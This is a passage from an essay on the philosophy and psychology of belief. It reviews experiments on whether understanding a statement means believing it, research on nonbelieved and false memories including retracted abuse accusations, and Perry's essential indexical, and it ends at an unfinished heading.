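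In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested this with invented facts about the Hopi language. Participants read statements such as "A tica is a fox" for eight seconds each, and then saw the word "true" or "false". On some trials they were interrupted by a tone that they had to respond to as fast as they could. Later they tried to recall which statements had been true. Interruption barely changed accuracy for true statements (55% without the tone, 58% with it), but reduced accuracy for false statements from 55% to 35%.

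The results fit Spinoza's theory, but they could also arise if the tone made participants forget some of the labels. Someone who has forgotten a label may well guess "true", since most of what people hear is true. She would then be right about the true statements and wrong about the false ones, even if she had believed none of them when she read them.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, looked at decisions as well as memory. Participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports in which black text was true and red text was false. In one report the false statements made the crime seem worse, and in the other they made it seem less serious. Half the participants also had to search for a digit while they read the false statements. Read the Sequences' *Do We Believe Everything We’re Told?*, an online essay, gives the average prison terms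 they recommended, on a scale from 0 to 20 years:

| | False statements made the crime seem worse | False statements made it seem less serious | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted | 11.15 years | 5.83 years | 5.32 years |
| Not distracted | 7.03 years | 6.03 years | 1.00 year |

Two more experiments, one of which used time pressure instead of distraction, had similar results. These results are better evidence that the false statements functioned in some ways as beliefs, because participants used them in deciding on a punishment. But they don't show when the participants came to believe the statements. Participants may have understood a red sentence without believing it, forgotten that it was red, and relied on it when they chose the punishment.

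Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, noticed that the Hopi statements were uninformative when false. Learning that a tica is *not* a fox tells you almost nothing, so you can only remember the original sentence and add that it is false, whereas learning that someone does not own a television tells you quite a lot about him. They showed 20 students faces with statements of both kinds. Interruption made students more likely to remember false statements as true, but only when the falsehood was uninformative, as with "this person drinks tea for breakfast". If understanding a statement always meant believing it first, interruption should also have left people believing the statements whose falsehood was informative.

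In Hasson and colleagues' second experiment, 16 students read a statement such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best" and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a word. They recognised words that the statement implied, such as "optimist", faster when they had learned that the statement was true than when they didn't yet know. The researchers concluded that people can suspend belief. But Mandelbaum thinks belief comes in degrees, so he could reply that the students believed the unlabelled statements a little and the ones labelled true more strongly.

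Prior knowledge also seems to matter, and nobody in the Hopi experiment could have known what a tica was. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don’t have to believe everything you read*, argue that background knowledge lets people check information quickly and efficiently. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in a conference poster, *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. Participants mistook false claims for true ones more often than the reverse when the claims were plausible, but less often when they were implausible. One would expect this result if people who forget a claim's label guess it from how likely the claim seems.

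In Pantazi and colleagues' version of the trial experiment, 74 students in Brussels listened to crime reports in which one speaker told the truth and the other read out false statements. Half the students also counted forms of the French verb *avoir*. False statements swayed students' judgements of the criminals by about half a standard deviation, both with the counting task (0.48) and without it (0.57). Students also misremembered false statements as true whether or not they were distracted. People may therefore be even more prone to accept falsehoods than Gilbert thought, but a lack of attention doesn't seem to explain why. A defender of Gilbert could say that counting verbs wasn't distracting enough, or that rejecting a claim is hard even with full attention.

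Being swayed by a statement is also different from believing it. Mandelbaum compares believing to getting angry at a rock after stubbing your toe on it, which people do while knowing that the rock isn't to blame. The comparison can be used against his view, because a student who hears a horrible detail about a criminal may likewise feel more hostile to the criminal, and recommend a harsher sentence, without believing the detail.

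Another way to test for belief is to see whether people draw conclusions from what they have read. *Illusory implications* reports three preregistered experiments in which people who had merely read a claim, such as that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903, changed their ratings of claims that it bears on, such as that the race went ahead during the World Wars. Familiarity can't easily explain this, because it should make every claim seem more true, and some ratings went down. *Illusory implications* presents the result as support for Gilbert. But reading a claim normally gives a person some reason to think it is true, so a Cartesian can say that participants accepted what they read for that reason.

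The Cartesian theory isn't secure either. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, complain that studies of the bias towards truth have let participants answer only "true" or "false". An undecided participant has to pick one, so her answer can't show whether she believed the claim or only leaned slightly towards it.

Mandelbaum's own claim is much stronger than what these experiments establish, because he applies it to propositions that people imagine as well as ones they hear or read. *Biased by our imaginings* points out that, on his view, reading the words "dogs are made of paper" makes you believe it, although you have probably changed your mind by now. Calling this a belief explains very little if it does hardly anything that beliefs do. Mandelbaum says that considering a proposition raises a person's credence to a level that would generally produce behaviour, given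 the right desires, but it is hard to think of anything a dog owner would do differently in the half-second before changing their mind. Until someone finds such a difference, it seems better to say that people *easily come* to believe what they understand, especially when they have no reason to doubt it, than to say that understanding is believing.

### The painter who thought he was inventing

Bertrand Russell held in 1921 that remembering an event involves believing that it happened. In his account, a person who remembers something has an image of it, together with a feeling of belief whose content is roughly "this occurred".

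C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher gave a counterexample in their paper "Remembering" (1966). Someone asks a painter for an imaginary scene. He paints a farmyard with a particular house and several people in particular clothes, and believes he has made it all up. His parents recognise it as a farm he saw just once, as a child. The details match too closely to be a coincidence. Martin and Deutscher conclude that he is remembering the farm, although he doesn't believe he ever saw it.

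They had a theory of memory that explains why. Roughly, a person remembers a past scene if:

1. he experienced it;
2. he now represents it, accurately enough;
3. his experience caused him to represent it now, by leaving a trace in him that preserved its details.

The third condition rules out a man who has completely forgotten the farm and paints it from his mother's description. The painter in the original example meets all three conditions, none of which concerns belief.

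One reply is that the farm has influenced the painter without his remembering it. In a similar real case, an American judge found in 1976 that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the tune of "He's So Fine" in his song "My Sweet Lord". It would be natural to say that the tune had stayed in Harrison's memory, but odd to say that he was remembering it while he thought he was composing. On this reply, something can be *in* a person's memory without belief, but *remembering* it requires more.

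Tulving's idea of episodic memory supports this reply, because he thought such memory involves an awareness of reliving one's own past, which the painter lacks. If the painter took part in a remember/know experiment with pictures of farms, he might well say that a picture of his own farm was new. In 2010 the philosopher Dorothea Debus added that a person who remembers something is disposed to take the memory into account when judging what happened. The painter isn't, since he thinks his image has nothing to do with the past.

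Defenders of Martin and Deutscher can argue that the painter, after seeing a photograph of the farm, would probably say, "So I was remembering it all along," rather than "So now I've started to remember it." That is some evidence that he was remembering while he painted, but his remark could also just mean that the details came from his memory.

The disagreement is partly about which sense of "remember" matters. The painter remembers if remembering depends only on where an image came from, but not if the image must also seem to him to come from his past. Even this stricter sense doesn't obviously require belief, because an image could feel like a memory to someone who had good reason to think it wasn't one. The experiments on vivid memories that people no longer believe test this possibility.

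### Beliefs about one's life without recollection

Some people with amnesia have the opposite combination. K.C., a Canadian whom Tulving and others studied for many years, suffered brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981. Afterwards he couldn't remember a single event from his life, though he still knew many facts about it. He knew that his family had a summer cottage and could point to it on a map, but he couldn't remember ever being there.

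K.C. believed that he had spent time at the cottage, and this belief was about the past and about himself. It still wasn't an episodic memory. So a belief can concern a person's own past without any recollection to support it, and he can keep it for decades. (Everybody has a few such beliefs. Most people are sure where they were born, and nobody remembers it.)

K.C. had learned those facts before his accident, when his episodic memory was working, so his case doesn't show that a person can acquire beliefs without it. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, had been damaged at birth or in childhood. They could barely remember what had happened earlier in the day. Yet all three went to mainstream schools, learned to read and write, and picked up a roughly normal stock of facts. They evidently didn't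 need to recollect their lessons to believe what their teachers had told them.

K.C. also had trouble imagining his future. When Tulving asked him what he would be doing the next day, he said he didn't know and described his mind as blank. This suggests that people use some of the same abilities to remember past events and imagine future ones, and the brain systems behind recollection seem to be involved in both.

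Seitz and colleagues propose that believing and remembering depend on each other throughout. In their account, the brain combines what a person perceives with its emotional value, and the result is a belief that she may not be aware of. Suppose a dog growls at Sydney in the park:

1. Working memory keeps the sequence of events in mind, so that she can work out what made the dog growl and step back.
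2. Episodic memory stores the encounter, including how unpleasant it was.
3. When she sees the dog again, she recalls where she met it before and what that meant to her, and so becomes aware that she believes it is dangerous.
4. She can then put the belief into words, and semantic memory stores the words.

They add that stories work somewhat differently because they depend on language from the start. They suggest that people store a story more deeply the more it moves them. Communities also repeat stories about their origins and religion, which helps turn these stories into lasting beliefs.

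This is a theoretical proposal based on other people's research. It plausibly explains how Sydney comes to avoid the dog, but the third step can't be how people become aware of all their beliefs, since K.C. could say that his family had a cottage without recalling anything that had happened there. The fourth step doesn't easily explain the creed, because the atheist's semantic memory also stores the words. Seitz and colleagues say that people can assess a claim's plausibility, trustworthiness and personal relevance before accepting it, which would help to explain why the atheist has the words without the belief. But then he differs from a believer in how he assesses the words, and memory only supplies them.

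## Memories that are not believed and beliefs that are not remembered

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had a vivid memory of someone trying to kidnap him when he was very small, and of his nanny fighting the attacker off. Years later he learned that the nanny had made the story up. He stopped believing it, but the memory remained. *On the Existence and Implications of Nonbelieved Memories*, by Otgaar, Mazzoni and Scoboria, mentions a similar case. The neurologist Oliver Sacks vividly remembered a bomb falling near his childhood home, and later learned that the scene came from a relative's letter.

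Psychologists call these *nonbelieved memories*, and describe them using two terms. *Recollection* is the experience of mentally reliving an event, with images and detail. *Belief in occurrence* is the judgement that the event really happened to oneself. The painter who thought he was inventing a farm had a real memory that didn't feel like one, whereas Piaget had something that felt like a memory of an event that never took place. Recollection and belief in occurrence can combine in four ways:

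| | Believes it happened | Doesn't believe it happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Recollects it** | Sydney relives putting beer in the fridge last night and believes that she did. | Piaget relives the kidnapping attempt but knows that his nanny invented it. |
| **Doesn't recollect it** | Sydney believes that her parents celebrated her first birthday but can't recall it. | Sydney neither recalls climbing Everest nor believes that she has. |

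Psychologists used to think it was rare to remember an event, as Piaget did, without believing it happened. In their *nested* model, people believe everything they remember and find everything they believe plausible, but not the other way round. In a 2004 study by Alan Scoboria and colleagues, people rated ten possible childhood events for plausibility, belief and memory. Their belief ratings were at least as high as their memory ratings 95.7% of the time. The other 4.3% could have been careless answers or cases like Piaget's.

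### How common they are

Mazzoni, Harvey and Scoboria (2010), in *Nonbelieved memories*, were the first to study unbelieved memories systematically. They asked students whether they could remember an event that they no longer believed had happened, and about 20% of the initial sample reported at least one. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (Clark, Nash and colleagues, 2012) puts the number of students at 1,593 and the share at "nearly a quarter". The lower figure may leave out people who misunderstood the question, a common problem in such surveys.

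Students who had such a memory also described one they still believed and an event they believed had happened but did not remember, such as one from a family story. They rated their nonbelieved memories about as highly as their believed ones for visual detail and the sense of reliving the event. However, the nonbelieved memories seemed less important to them, were less connected to their other memories and involved more negative emotions. Most of the nonbelieved memories were about events in middle to late childhood.

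Later surveys of American online workers produced similar or higher figures. In *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them*, Burnell, Nash and colleagues (2022) found that 28%, 26% and 45% of people in three samples reported a nonbelieved memory. One person remembered being chased by geese at an eighth birthday party, but suspected that the geese came from a television programme.

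In all these surveys, researchers first told people that such memories exist and then asked if they had one. Scoboria and Jennifer Talarico used a less direct method in 2013. Without mentioning disbelief, they asked people to recall five events from a particular period of their lives and then rate each one. Between 3.0% and 6.4% of the events were nonbelieved memories, and the rate was highest for events between the ages of 6 and 12.

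Otgaar and colleagues contrast this rate of about 5% with the 20% from direct questions. They suggest that people who are simply asked for memories offer ones they believe, because they think researchers want that kind. This may be true, but the two figures don't obviously conflict, because the 5% is a share of events and the 20% is a share of people. If each event has a 5% chance of being a nonbelieved memory and the events are independent, a person who recalls five has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>) of recalling at least one that is nonbelieved. The indirect method may also pick up milder cases, in which someone rates belief only slightly below recollection.

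### Taking the belief away

Researchers had been planting false memories in people since the 1990s, and at the end of each study they told participants the truth. In 2013, Otgaar, Scoboria and Tom Smeets studied how this affected the memories. They convinced some adults and ten-year-old children that they had ridden in a hot-air balloon when they were little, and then told them the ride was made up. Of those who had formed a false memory, 40% now had a nonbelieved memory, meaning they still remembered the ride but no longer believed it had happened. Strong false memories were more likely to become nonbelieved, and the adults still had their nonbelieved memories a month later.

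Clark and colleagues used doctored videos to do something similar with recent events:

1. Each of 20 participants copied 26 simple actions that a researcher performed in front of them, while a camera filmed them both.
2. After the participant had left, the researcher filmed himself performing two more actions, such as saluting. He combined this footage with shots of the participant watching him.
3. Two days later, the participant saw the doctored clips among real ones. They then rated, from 1 to 8, how strongly they remembered performing various actions and how strongly they believed they had.
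4. About four hours after that, the researchers revealed which clips were fake, and the participant rated the actions again.

| Action | Belief before | Belief after | Memory before | Memory after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really performed | 7.15 | 6.48 | 7.30 | 6.48 |
| Faked in the video | 5.93 | 2.63 | 5.78 | 3.73 |
| Neither performed nor faked | 2.20 | 2.83 | 2.33 | 2.55 |

Learning the truth lowered belief in the fake actions by 3.30 points and memory of them by 2.05. Belief fell to about the same level as for actions that the participants had neither performed nor seen in the video, but memory stayed higher. Memory exceeded belief by three points or more for 5% of the fake actions before the participants learned the truth and for 25% afterwards.

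The remaining memories weren't very vivid on average. Their rating of 3.73 was below the middle of the scale, and when participants rated 25 specific characteristics, such as visual detail, the fake actions didn't differ significantly from the ones that had never come up. Only 10 of the 120 final pairs of ratings combined a memory rating of 7 or 8 with a belief rating of 6 or less, and a belief rating of 6 out of 8 doesn't really indicate disbelief.

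In 2014, Giuliana Mazzoni, Andrew Clark and Robert Nash gave people the same kind of feedback about actions they really had performed. It again lowered belief more than recollection. In another experiment, researchers denied that participants had performed some of the actions they remembered. Participants often resisted, but a majority ended up with at least one nonbelieved memory. They stopped believing false memories more often than true ones, so they retained some ability to tell the two apart.

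Bertrand Russell claimed that remembering an event involves believing that it happened. The experiments on true memories matter more to this claim than Piaget's case, which isn't a good counterexample because there was no kidnapping for him to remember. On Martin and Deutscher's theory, which requires that the person experienced the event, he only seemed to remember it. Suppose instead that someone did salute and still recollects doing so, but stops believing it because a researcher says that it never happened. Her experience presumably still causes the image in her mind, so if she has entirely stopped believing that she saluted, she remembers the event without believing that it happened. Russell's defenders could reply that she probably still half believes it.

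### Believing a story about oneself

People can also believe something about their past only because someone told them it happened. In *Unringing the bell* (2024), Greene, Ryan and colleagues gave 123 people a false story about getting lost in a shop at the age of five, along with three true stories from their childhoods. The researchers said all four stories came from a relative, usually the participant's mother, and used real details about family shopping trips. In one version, the child ran ahead to look at the Lego, couldn't find his mother and cried until an elderly lady helped him.

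After two interviews, 17 participants (14%) said they remembered getting lost. Another 64 (52%) didn't remember it but believed it had happened. Such a belief is reasonable, since people learn most of what they know about their early childhoods from their parents. Zhang, Otgaar and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust*, note that suggestion generally produces false beliefs more easily than false recollections. Someone who has come to believe a false story may then build a recollection out of details from other events and general ideas of what such events are like.

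The interviewers then told participants that the story was false. Right afterwards, only 8 people still believed it, while 13 said they still remembered it. Nine of those 13 no longer believed it. Of the 101 participants who answered a follow-up survey three days later, six still reported the memory, and only two of those six believed it. Both seemed to think they had got lost on some other occasion, which may well be true, since their parents could have forgotten it.

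In this study, belief fell sharply within minutes, while the memories took longer to fade. Participants may have needed time to rethink what they had pictured. But as Greene and colleagues acknowledge, some may also have been embarrassed to say that they didn't remember something they had just described in detail. The memories that lasted tended to be clearer and to come to mind more easily.

### Why people stop believing

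In a study published in 2015, Scoboria and colleagues sorted people's explanations for giving up belief in a memory into eight kinds. Suppose that Sydney remembers riding an elephant through her village when she was six. In order of how often people gave them, the eight reasons would look something like this:

| Reason | Sydney's version |
|---|---|
| What other people say | Her parents tell her there was never an elephant. |
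| Plausibility | She realises that nobody would let a six-year-old ride an elephant down a main road. |
| Another source | She decides that she must have dreamed it. |
| The memory itself | It is fuzzy, and she can't recall feeling frightened. |
| Physical evidence | A photograph from that day shows her on a pony. |
| Beliefs about memory | She has read that childhood memories are unreliable. |
| Views of herself or others | Her father was much too cautious to allow it. |
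| Wanting not to believe it | She fell off, and would rather it had never happened. |

About half of the reports mentioned what other people had said. Seven of the eight reasons bear on whether the event happened, or could seem to, which is what one would expect if belief is answerable to truth. The last reason is more like wishful thinking. Otgaar and colleagues ask whether some people cope with intrusive memories of trauma in this way, and say that a few reported cases support the idea. They also describe people as "choosing" to withdraw belief, but Sydney doesn't choose in any strong sense when she looks at a photograph and concludes that the elephant was a pony.

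*Reality monitoring*, a theory that Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed in 1981, offers one explanation of why the memory itself survives. On this theory, memories aren't reliably labelled with their source. When an image of an elephant ride comes to mind, Sydney has to judge whether it comes from an event, a dream or a film. She goes partly by how much visual and spatial detail it has, since memories of real events tend to have more, and partly by whether it fits with what else she knows. If her parents tell her that there was no elephant, she can attribute the image to a dream, but it still has the detail that made it feel like a memory. Similarly, a straight stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows that it is straight.

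This leaves open whether the belief has to come first. Clark and colleagues compare belief to scaffolding, which might be needed to build a memory even if the memory can stand without it afterwards. An image that a person did not believe at first would probably seem like imagination. But some participants rated memory above belief before learning that any of the clips were fake, which Clark and colleagues take as a hint that memories can sometimes form without belief. It is only a hint, because the same thing happened about as often with actions that appeared in no video, where random variation is a likely explanation.

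### What kind of judgement belief in occurrence is

Recollection and belief in occurrence usually go together, but they seem to be distinct. In 2014, Scoboria and colleagues asked several questions about each to test whether both reflect a person's overall confidence in a memory. The answers suggested two *latent factors*, hidden variables that explain why answers to different questions rise and fall together. One factor was for recollection and the other was for belief in occurrence. If all the questions had measured the same thing, the answers should have depended on a single factor.

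The two factors also had different predictors. According to Zhang and colleagues, perceptual detail, reliving, emotional intensity and how specific the event was predicted recollection well but not belief, while plausibility did the reverse. Finding two factors in a questionnaire doesn't prove that the mind has two separate mechanisms. People often infer that something happened from how well they recollect it, which would connect belief and recollection however different they are.

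Belief in occurrence is a person's overall judgment of whether something happened, based on whatever evidence they have. It differs from a "know" answer in a remember/know test, which reports recognition. Sydney can believe that she had a first birthday party entirely because of photographs, without any feeling of recognition. People can also base this judgment on a recollection, as when they answer "remember", so the two answers don't separate recollection from belief.

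Belief in occurrence also differs from *belief in accuracy*, which concerns the details. Sydney may be certain that she had a fifth birthday party but doubt that the cake was blue. Conversely, she might vividly remember a car breaking down on a family holiday, confirm every detail with her brother, and then discover that she had stayed at home that week and got the whole story from him. She would still believe her memory of the breakdown was accurate, but no longer that it had happened to her. Psychologists call these *borrowed memories*. Some people refuse to give them up, and some identical twins each insist that the same childhood experience was theirs.

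### How much disbelief there is

People's ratings often suggest that their belief in a "nonbelieved memory" has only weakened, despite the name. In the 2014 study, people on average rated recollection of their nonbelieved memories at about 5.2 out of 7 and belief at about 3.5. In *Sub-types of nonbelieved memories reveal differential outcomes of challenges to memories*, Scoboria, Nash and Mazzoni (2016) examined whether these averages hid several kinds of case. They used cluster analysis, which sorts similar cases into groups, on 320 reports and then on another 308.

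| Group | Recollection | Belief in occurrence | Average gap, first set | Average gap, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Strong | Well below the middle of the scale | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Grain of doubt | Strong | Only slightly lower than recollection | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Weak | Moderate | Somewhat lower than recollection | 0.89 | 0.28 |

Each group made up about a third of the first set. So if a fifth of people report a nonbelieved memory, perhaps only one person in fifteen has one like Piaget's, though this estimate is very rough because the figures come from different samples. People in the grain-of-doubt group were less likely than the others to say they had questioned whether the event was plausible (20.5% against 37% in the first set).

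Even slight doubt about a memory may be meaningful. People usually rate their belief in ordinary memories at least as high as their recollection, so a lower belief rating suggests that they have had second thoughts. But the three groups may not be naturally distinct kinds, because the method that produced them always divides cases into as many groups as the researchers request. Scoboria and colleagues judged that anything from three to eight groups was possible and chose three as the simplest good solution. They then assumed three groups again in the second set. The results would look much the same if doubt varied by degrees, from none to complete.

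When the researchers added questions about accuracy, the classic and grain-of-doubt groups each split in two. Some people with classic nonbelieved memories doubted both the event and its details. Others were confident of the details, as one would expect with borrowed memories.

People may also report a nonbelieved memory because the researcher seems to expect one. Just before asking about it, Greene's interviewers explained the difference between believing and remembering, using the example of adults who remember seeing Santa Claus come down the chimney. A participant who has just described getting lost and then learned that it never happened might say "I remember it but don't believe it" to avoid contradicting herself or the interviewer.

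Participants in that study were later asked whether they had exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer; 17% said "definitely" or "probably", and 76% said "probably not" or "definitely not". This is only moderately reassuring, because someone who went along with the interviewer might also be unwilling to admit it. Scoboria and Talarico's indirect method addresses this problem better, since it gave people no reason to think that anyone wanted nonbelieved memories. But its results also depend the most on whether a small gap between two ratings means anything. The surveys, the experiments and cases like Piaget's seem to establish that nonbelieved memories exist, but estimates of how common they are depend heavily on the method and on how much disbelief a researcher requires.

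### Whether they still affect people

A memory may still influence what people do after they stop believing it, even though beliefs guide behaviour. One participant in Burnell and colleagues' research remembered a piece of metal flying into his eye during home renovations, and doctors telling him that they couldn't remove it. A few years later, another doctor found no metal there, and the participant realised that there had been no accident. He still had the memory, and it might still have made him more careful.

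To find out whether such memories have any influence, the researchers asked people how far a memory guided their behaviour, shaped their sense of who they were or helped them to connect with others. They asked about helpful and harmful versions of each. In the first two experiments, they compared people who had a disbelieved memory with people who described an ordinary one. In the third, 321 people rated one of each from about the same age. The average ratings, from 1 to 7, were:

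| Experiment | Helpful, disbelieved | Helpful, believed | Harmful, disbelieved | Harmful, believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.06 | 3.18 | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 3.35 | 2.32 | 2.23 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.74 | 2.27 | 2.26 |

In the second and third experiments, people found disbelieved memories less helpful than believed ones, but none of the experiments showed a clear difference in harm. In a fourth, 298 people rated the memory they doubted most and one they believed. They said they thought and talked about the two equally often for the purposes on the list. Across the experiments, how strongly people believed a memory was at best weakly related to how much they thought it affected them. Harm was more closely related to the negative feelings a memory caused.

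These are people's own opinions about what influences them, which aren't always accurate. They also hadn't fully stopped believing the disbelieved memories, since their average belief in them ranged from 3.67 to 4.51 out of 7 in the first three experiments. The question was whether the event "really occurred in the way I remember it", which mixes occurrence with accuracy, so some may have been sure that the event never happened but confident about the people and places in it.

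By contrast, Burnell and colleagues cite a behavioural study in which participants falsely remembered seeing a word on a list, and this helped them solve a related puzzle. Participants who had learned that their memory was wrong lost the advantage. Greene and colleagues likewise think that people act on memories mainly when they believe them, and cite research in which false memories of getting ill from a food made people less willing to eat it.

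Even if disbelieved memories affect behaviour, it doesn't follow that people secretly believe them. Imagining a car crash can make someone drive more slowly, although she knows it hasn't happened. In the same way, the man's memory of metal in his eye could lead him to wear goggles, because it gives him a vivid idea of what an accident would be like. But a person who believes something can also use it as a premise, and the man can no longer use the accident as one. He no longer has any reason, for example, to warn hospital staff about metal in his eye before a scan.

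### Distrusting one's own memory

Some people stopped believing a particular memory because of their beliefs about memory in general. People also differ greatly in how much they trust their own memories, and earlier studies found that those with high *memory distrust* report more nonbelieved memories. This fits the idea that they give less weight to recollection when deciding what happened, but it doesn't show what causes what.

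Zhang and colleagues therefore tried to create distrust experimentally. Their 622 participants looked at 40 pictures and took two memory tests the next day. After the first test, some participants were told that they were unusually prone to "remembering" pictures they hadn't seen, and others that they were unusually prone to forgetting pictures they had. This feedback was partly false. A control group received no feedback. The researchers then measured how much evidence people needed before they said they had seen a picture before, with zero meaning no bias and higher scores meaning more caution. The control group scored 0.16, those warned about false memories scored 0.40, and those warned about forgetting scored −0.15.

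The warnings changed belief ratings in the same directions, by 0.46 of a point on an 8-point scale. But they also changed recollection ratings, by 0.28 and 0.48 of a point, so belief didn't change on its own. The warnings hardly affected how much participants said they distrusted their memories. Participants were offered a cash bonus for accuracy, so they may simply have changed tactics when unsure. The study shows that people adjust their judgements about the past when they are told their memory is faulty, but it doesn't show that distrust is the reason.

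People's existing levels of distrust also provided some evidence. Among people who reported equally strong recollection of a picture, those who generally worried more about false memories tended to believe slightly less strongly that they had seen it. This is what one would expect if belief in occurrence reflects everything a person thinks she knows, including how good her memory is.

### Retracted memories of abuse

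These questions are most serious when people accuse someone of abuse and later withdraw the accusation. *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 articles about such people, whom researchers call *retractors*. In one study of 40 retractors, 37 had first recovered their memories during therapy, and 33 said their therapist had suggested the abuse before they remembered any. Retracting the memories usually took longer than recovering them.

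In a 2023 study by Chunlin Li and colleagues, retractors rated how strongly they believed the abuse had happened and how well they recollected it, for the periods before and after they retracted. Average belief fell from 6.09 to 2.61, while recollection didn't differ significantly, which resembles the pattern with the doctored videos. However, the retractors rated their earlier states of mind from memory, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that recollection stayed the same. In a 2017 study of retractors' accounts, James Ost found that some described nonbelieved memories, but others showed no sign of ever having recollected the abuse they once believed had happened.

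The most important reason retractors gave was outside evidence, such as media reports about similar cases that made them doubt their own, whereas students in other studies mostly mentioned what other people had told them.

Critics of this research point out that a retraction doesn't show that the original memory was false. People can disown true memories, as the experiments with genuine actions confirm, and social pressure can lead people to retract memories as well as to recover them. In one survey, 20 retractors said they had felt more pressure when they recovered their memories than when they retracted them, but this too is their own account. Otgaar and colleagues, who are sceptical of repressed memories, accept that in many cases nobody knows what happened, but argue that the retractors' accounts fit well with what experiments have shown about suggestion. That fit makes it more likely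 that therapy produced some of these memories, but it can't settle whether a particular person's memory was false. A retractor may have lost her belief for good reasons or bad ones, and we can't tell which from how vividly she still remembers the abuse.

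## What beliefs have to do with the self

Connors and Halligan say that beliefs have a "self-referential element" that knowledge may lack. They could mean at least four things: that beliefs are about the believer, that people can have beliefs only by thinking of themselves as "I", that a believer must be able to recognise a belief as her own, or that people treat their beliefs as part of who they are. Beliefs need not be about the believer, since people also have beliefs about things like fridges and the Swiss parliament. A memory can also be about the person who has it without being believed. Piaget's memory of the kidnapping was still about Piaget after he stopped believing it.

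### Beliefs about oneself

Most beliefs aren't obviously about the believer, though some are, such as Sydney's belief that she is good at mental arithmetic. Being about the self doesn't distinguish belief from knowledge, because people also know a lot about themselves, including their names and shoe sizes.

Other people sometimes know more about us than we do. *Believing in one's abilities* (Neubauer and Hofer, 2022) reviews research on how well people estimate their own intelligence, creativity and other abilities. These estimates correlate at only about 0.3 with test scores, school grades and similar measures. In Neubauer and Hofer's own studies, friends and peers often judged a person's verbal intelligence more accurately than that person did. So Sydney may merely believe that she is good with words, while her friend knows it.

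Beliefs about oneself could still be a special kind of state. *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief* (Bruns, Scholz and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this in the brains of 27 people, mostly students. While being scanned, participants read 120 short statements that a person had some trait, such as being lazy. A third of the statements were about the participant, a third about a friend or relative of their choice, and a third about Angela Merkel, the former German chancellor. After each statement, participants said whether it was true or false and rated how certain they were.

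| Statements about | Judged true | Average certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 65.3% | 77.4% |
| A close person | 62.9% | 79.4% |
| Angela Merkel | 53.5% | 62.1% |

Bruns and colleagues found that part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low at the front of the brain that other research links to reward and value, was more active when people read statements they judged true than when they read statements they judged false. This effect did not differ significantly between statements about oneself and statements about others. The area overlapped with one that members of the same group had found in an earlier study of statements about facts, politics, religion, conspiracy theories and superstition. Another region, higher up, was more active the less certain people were, and also overlapped with the earlier results. Bruns and colleagues conclude that beliefs about oneself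 share neural correlates with belief in general.

Bruns and colleagues acknowledge that 27 people were probably too few, so they could have missed a real difference. When the two kinds of statement were analysed separately, judging a statement true had a significant effect only for statements about the participant. That doesn't show the effect was larger for those statements, since the effect for statements about other people might have just missed significance. But an earlier study of Chinese and Danish participants found a stronger effect in this region for beliefs about oneself than for beliefs about a celebrity. Bruns and colleagues also didn't measure how flattering each trait was, so some of the activity may reflect the pleasure of agreeing that one is kind.

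The study can't settle whether self-reference belongs in the definition of belief. It counted every answer of "true" as a belief, including answers about Merkel, so its method assumed that beliefs needn't be about the believer. It also didn't compare belief with knowledge, since a student who knew she was lazy and one who merely thought so would both have answered "true". The scans provide some weak evidence that accepting a statement about oneself and accepting one about politics are the same sort of process, since two quite different patterns would have given more reason to suspect two kinds of state.

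### The shopper with the torn sack

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker each time he went round the aisle. Then he realised that the sack was in his own trolley. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) asks what he came to believe at that moment, since a new belief must have made him stop.

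The obvious answer is the belief that he would express by saying "I am making a mess". The word "I" is an *indexical*, which means that what it refers to depends on who says it, just as "now" depends on when someone says it. One might expect to be able to replace "I" with another description of Perry, but none of the replacements explains why he stopped:

- **"The shopper with the torn sack is making a mess."** Perry believed this all along, and it kept him walking.
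- **"John Perry is making a mess."** This would make him stop only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains "I" again.
- **"The only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi is making a mess."** This has the same problem, and it might not even be true. Perry could have forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket, and he would still have been right that he was making a mess.
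- **"He is making a mess."** Perry might say this while pointing at a man in a mirror, without realising that the man is himself. He would be right about who was spilling the sugar, but he would only walk faster.

Perry found the same problem with time and place. A professor who has believed all day that a meeting starts at noon gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts *now*. Two lost hikers can agree with every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about which lake they are standing beside.

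Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in a 2013 book that "I" is not special here. Suppose a woman who wants to meet Mark Twain learns that Samuel Clemens is next door. To explain why she knocks, we have to add that she believes Clemens is Twain, although nobody thinks "Twain" is an essential indexical. But the belief we add in her case contains no indexical, whereas the one we add in Perry's case always seems to contain "I". In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still maintains that there are, in the sense he meant.

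Perry's solution was to distinguish *what* a person believes from the *belief state* she is in. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state, which leads each of them to check their own trolley. But they believe different things, because each belief is about a different shopper. Another shopper who sees Perry's torn sack can believe the same thing about Perry that he does, but she is in a different state, so she doesn't check her trolley. A person's beliefs can even change while her state stays the same. Rip Van Winkle woke after twenty years still in the state that had once given him a true belief that he was young.

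### The two gods

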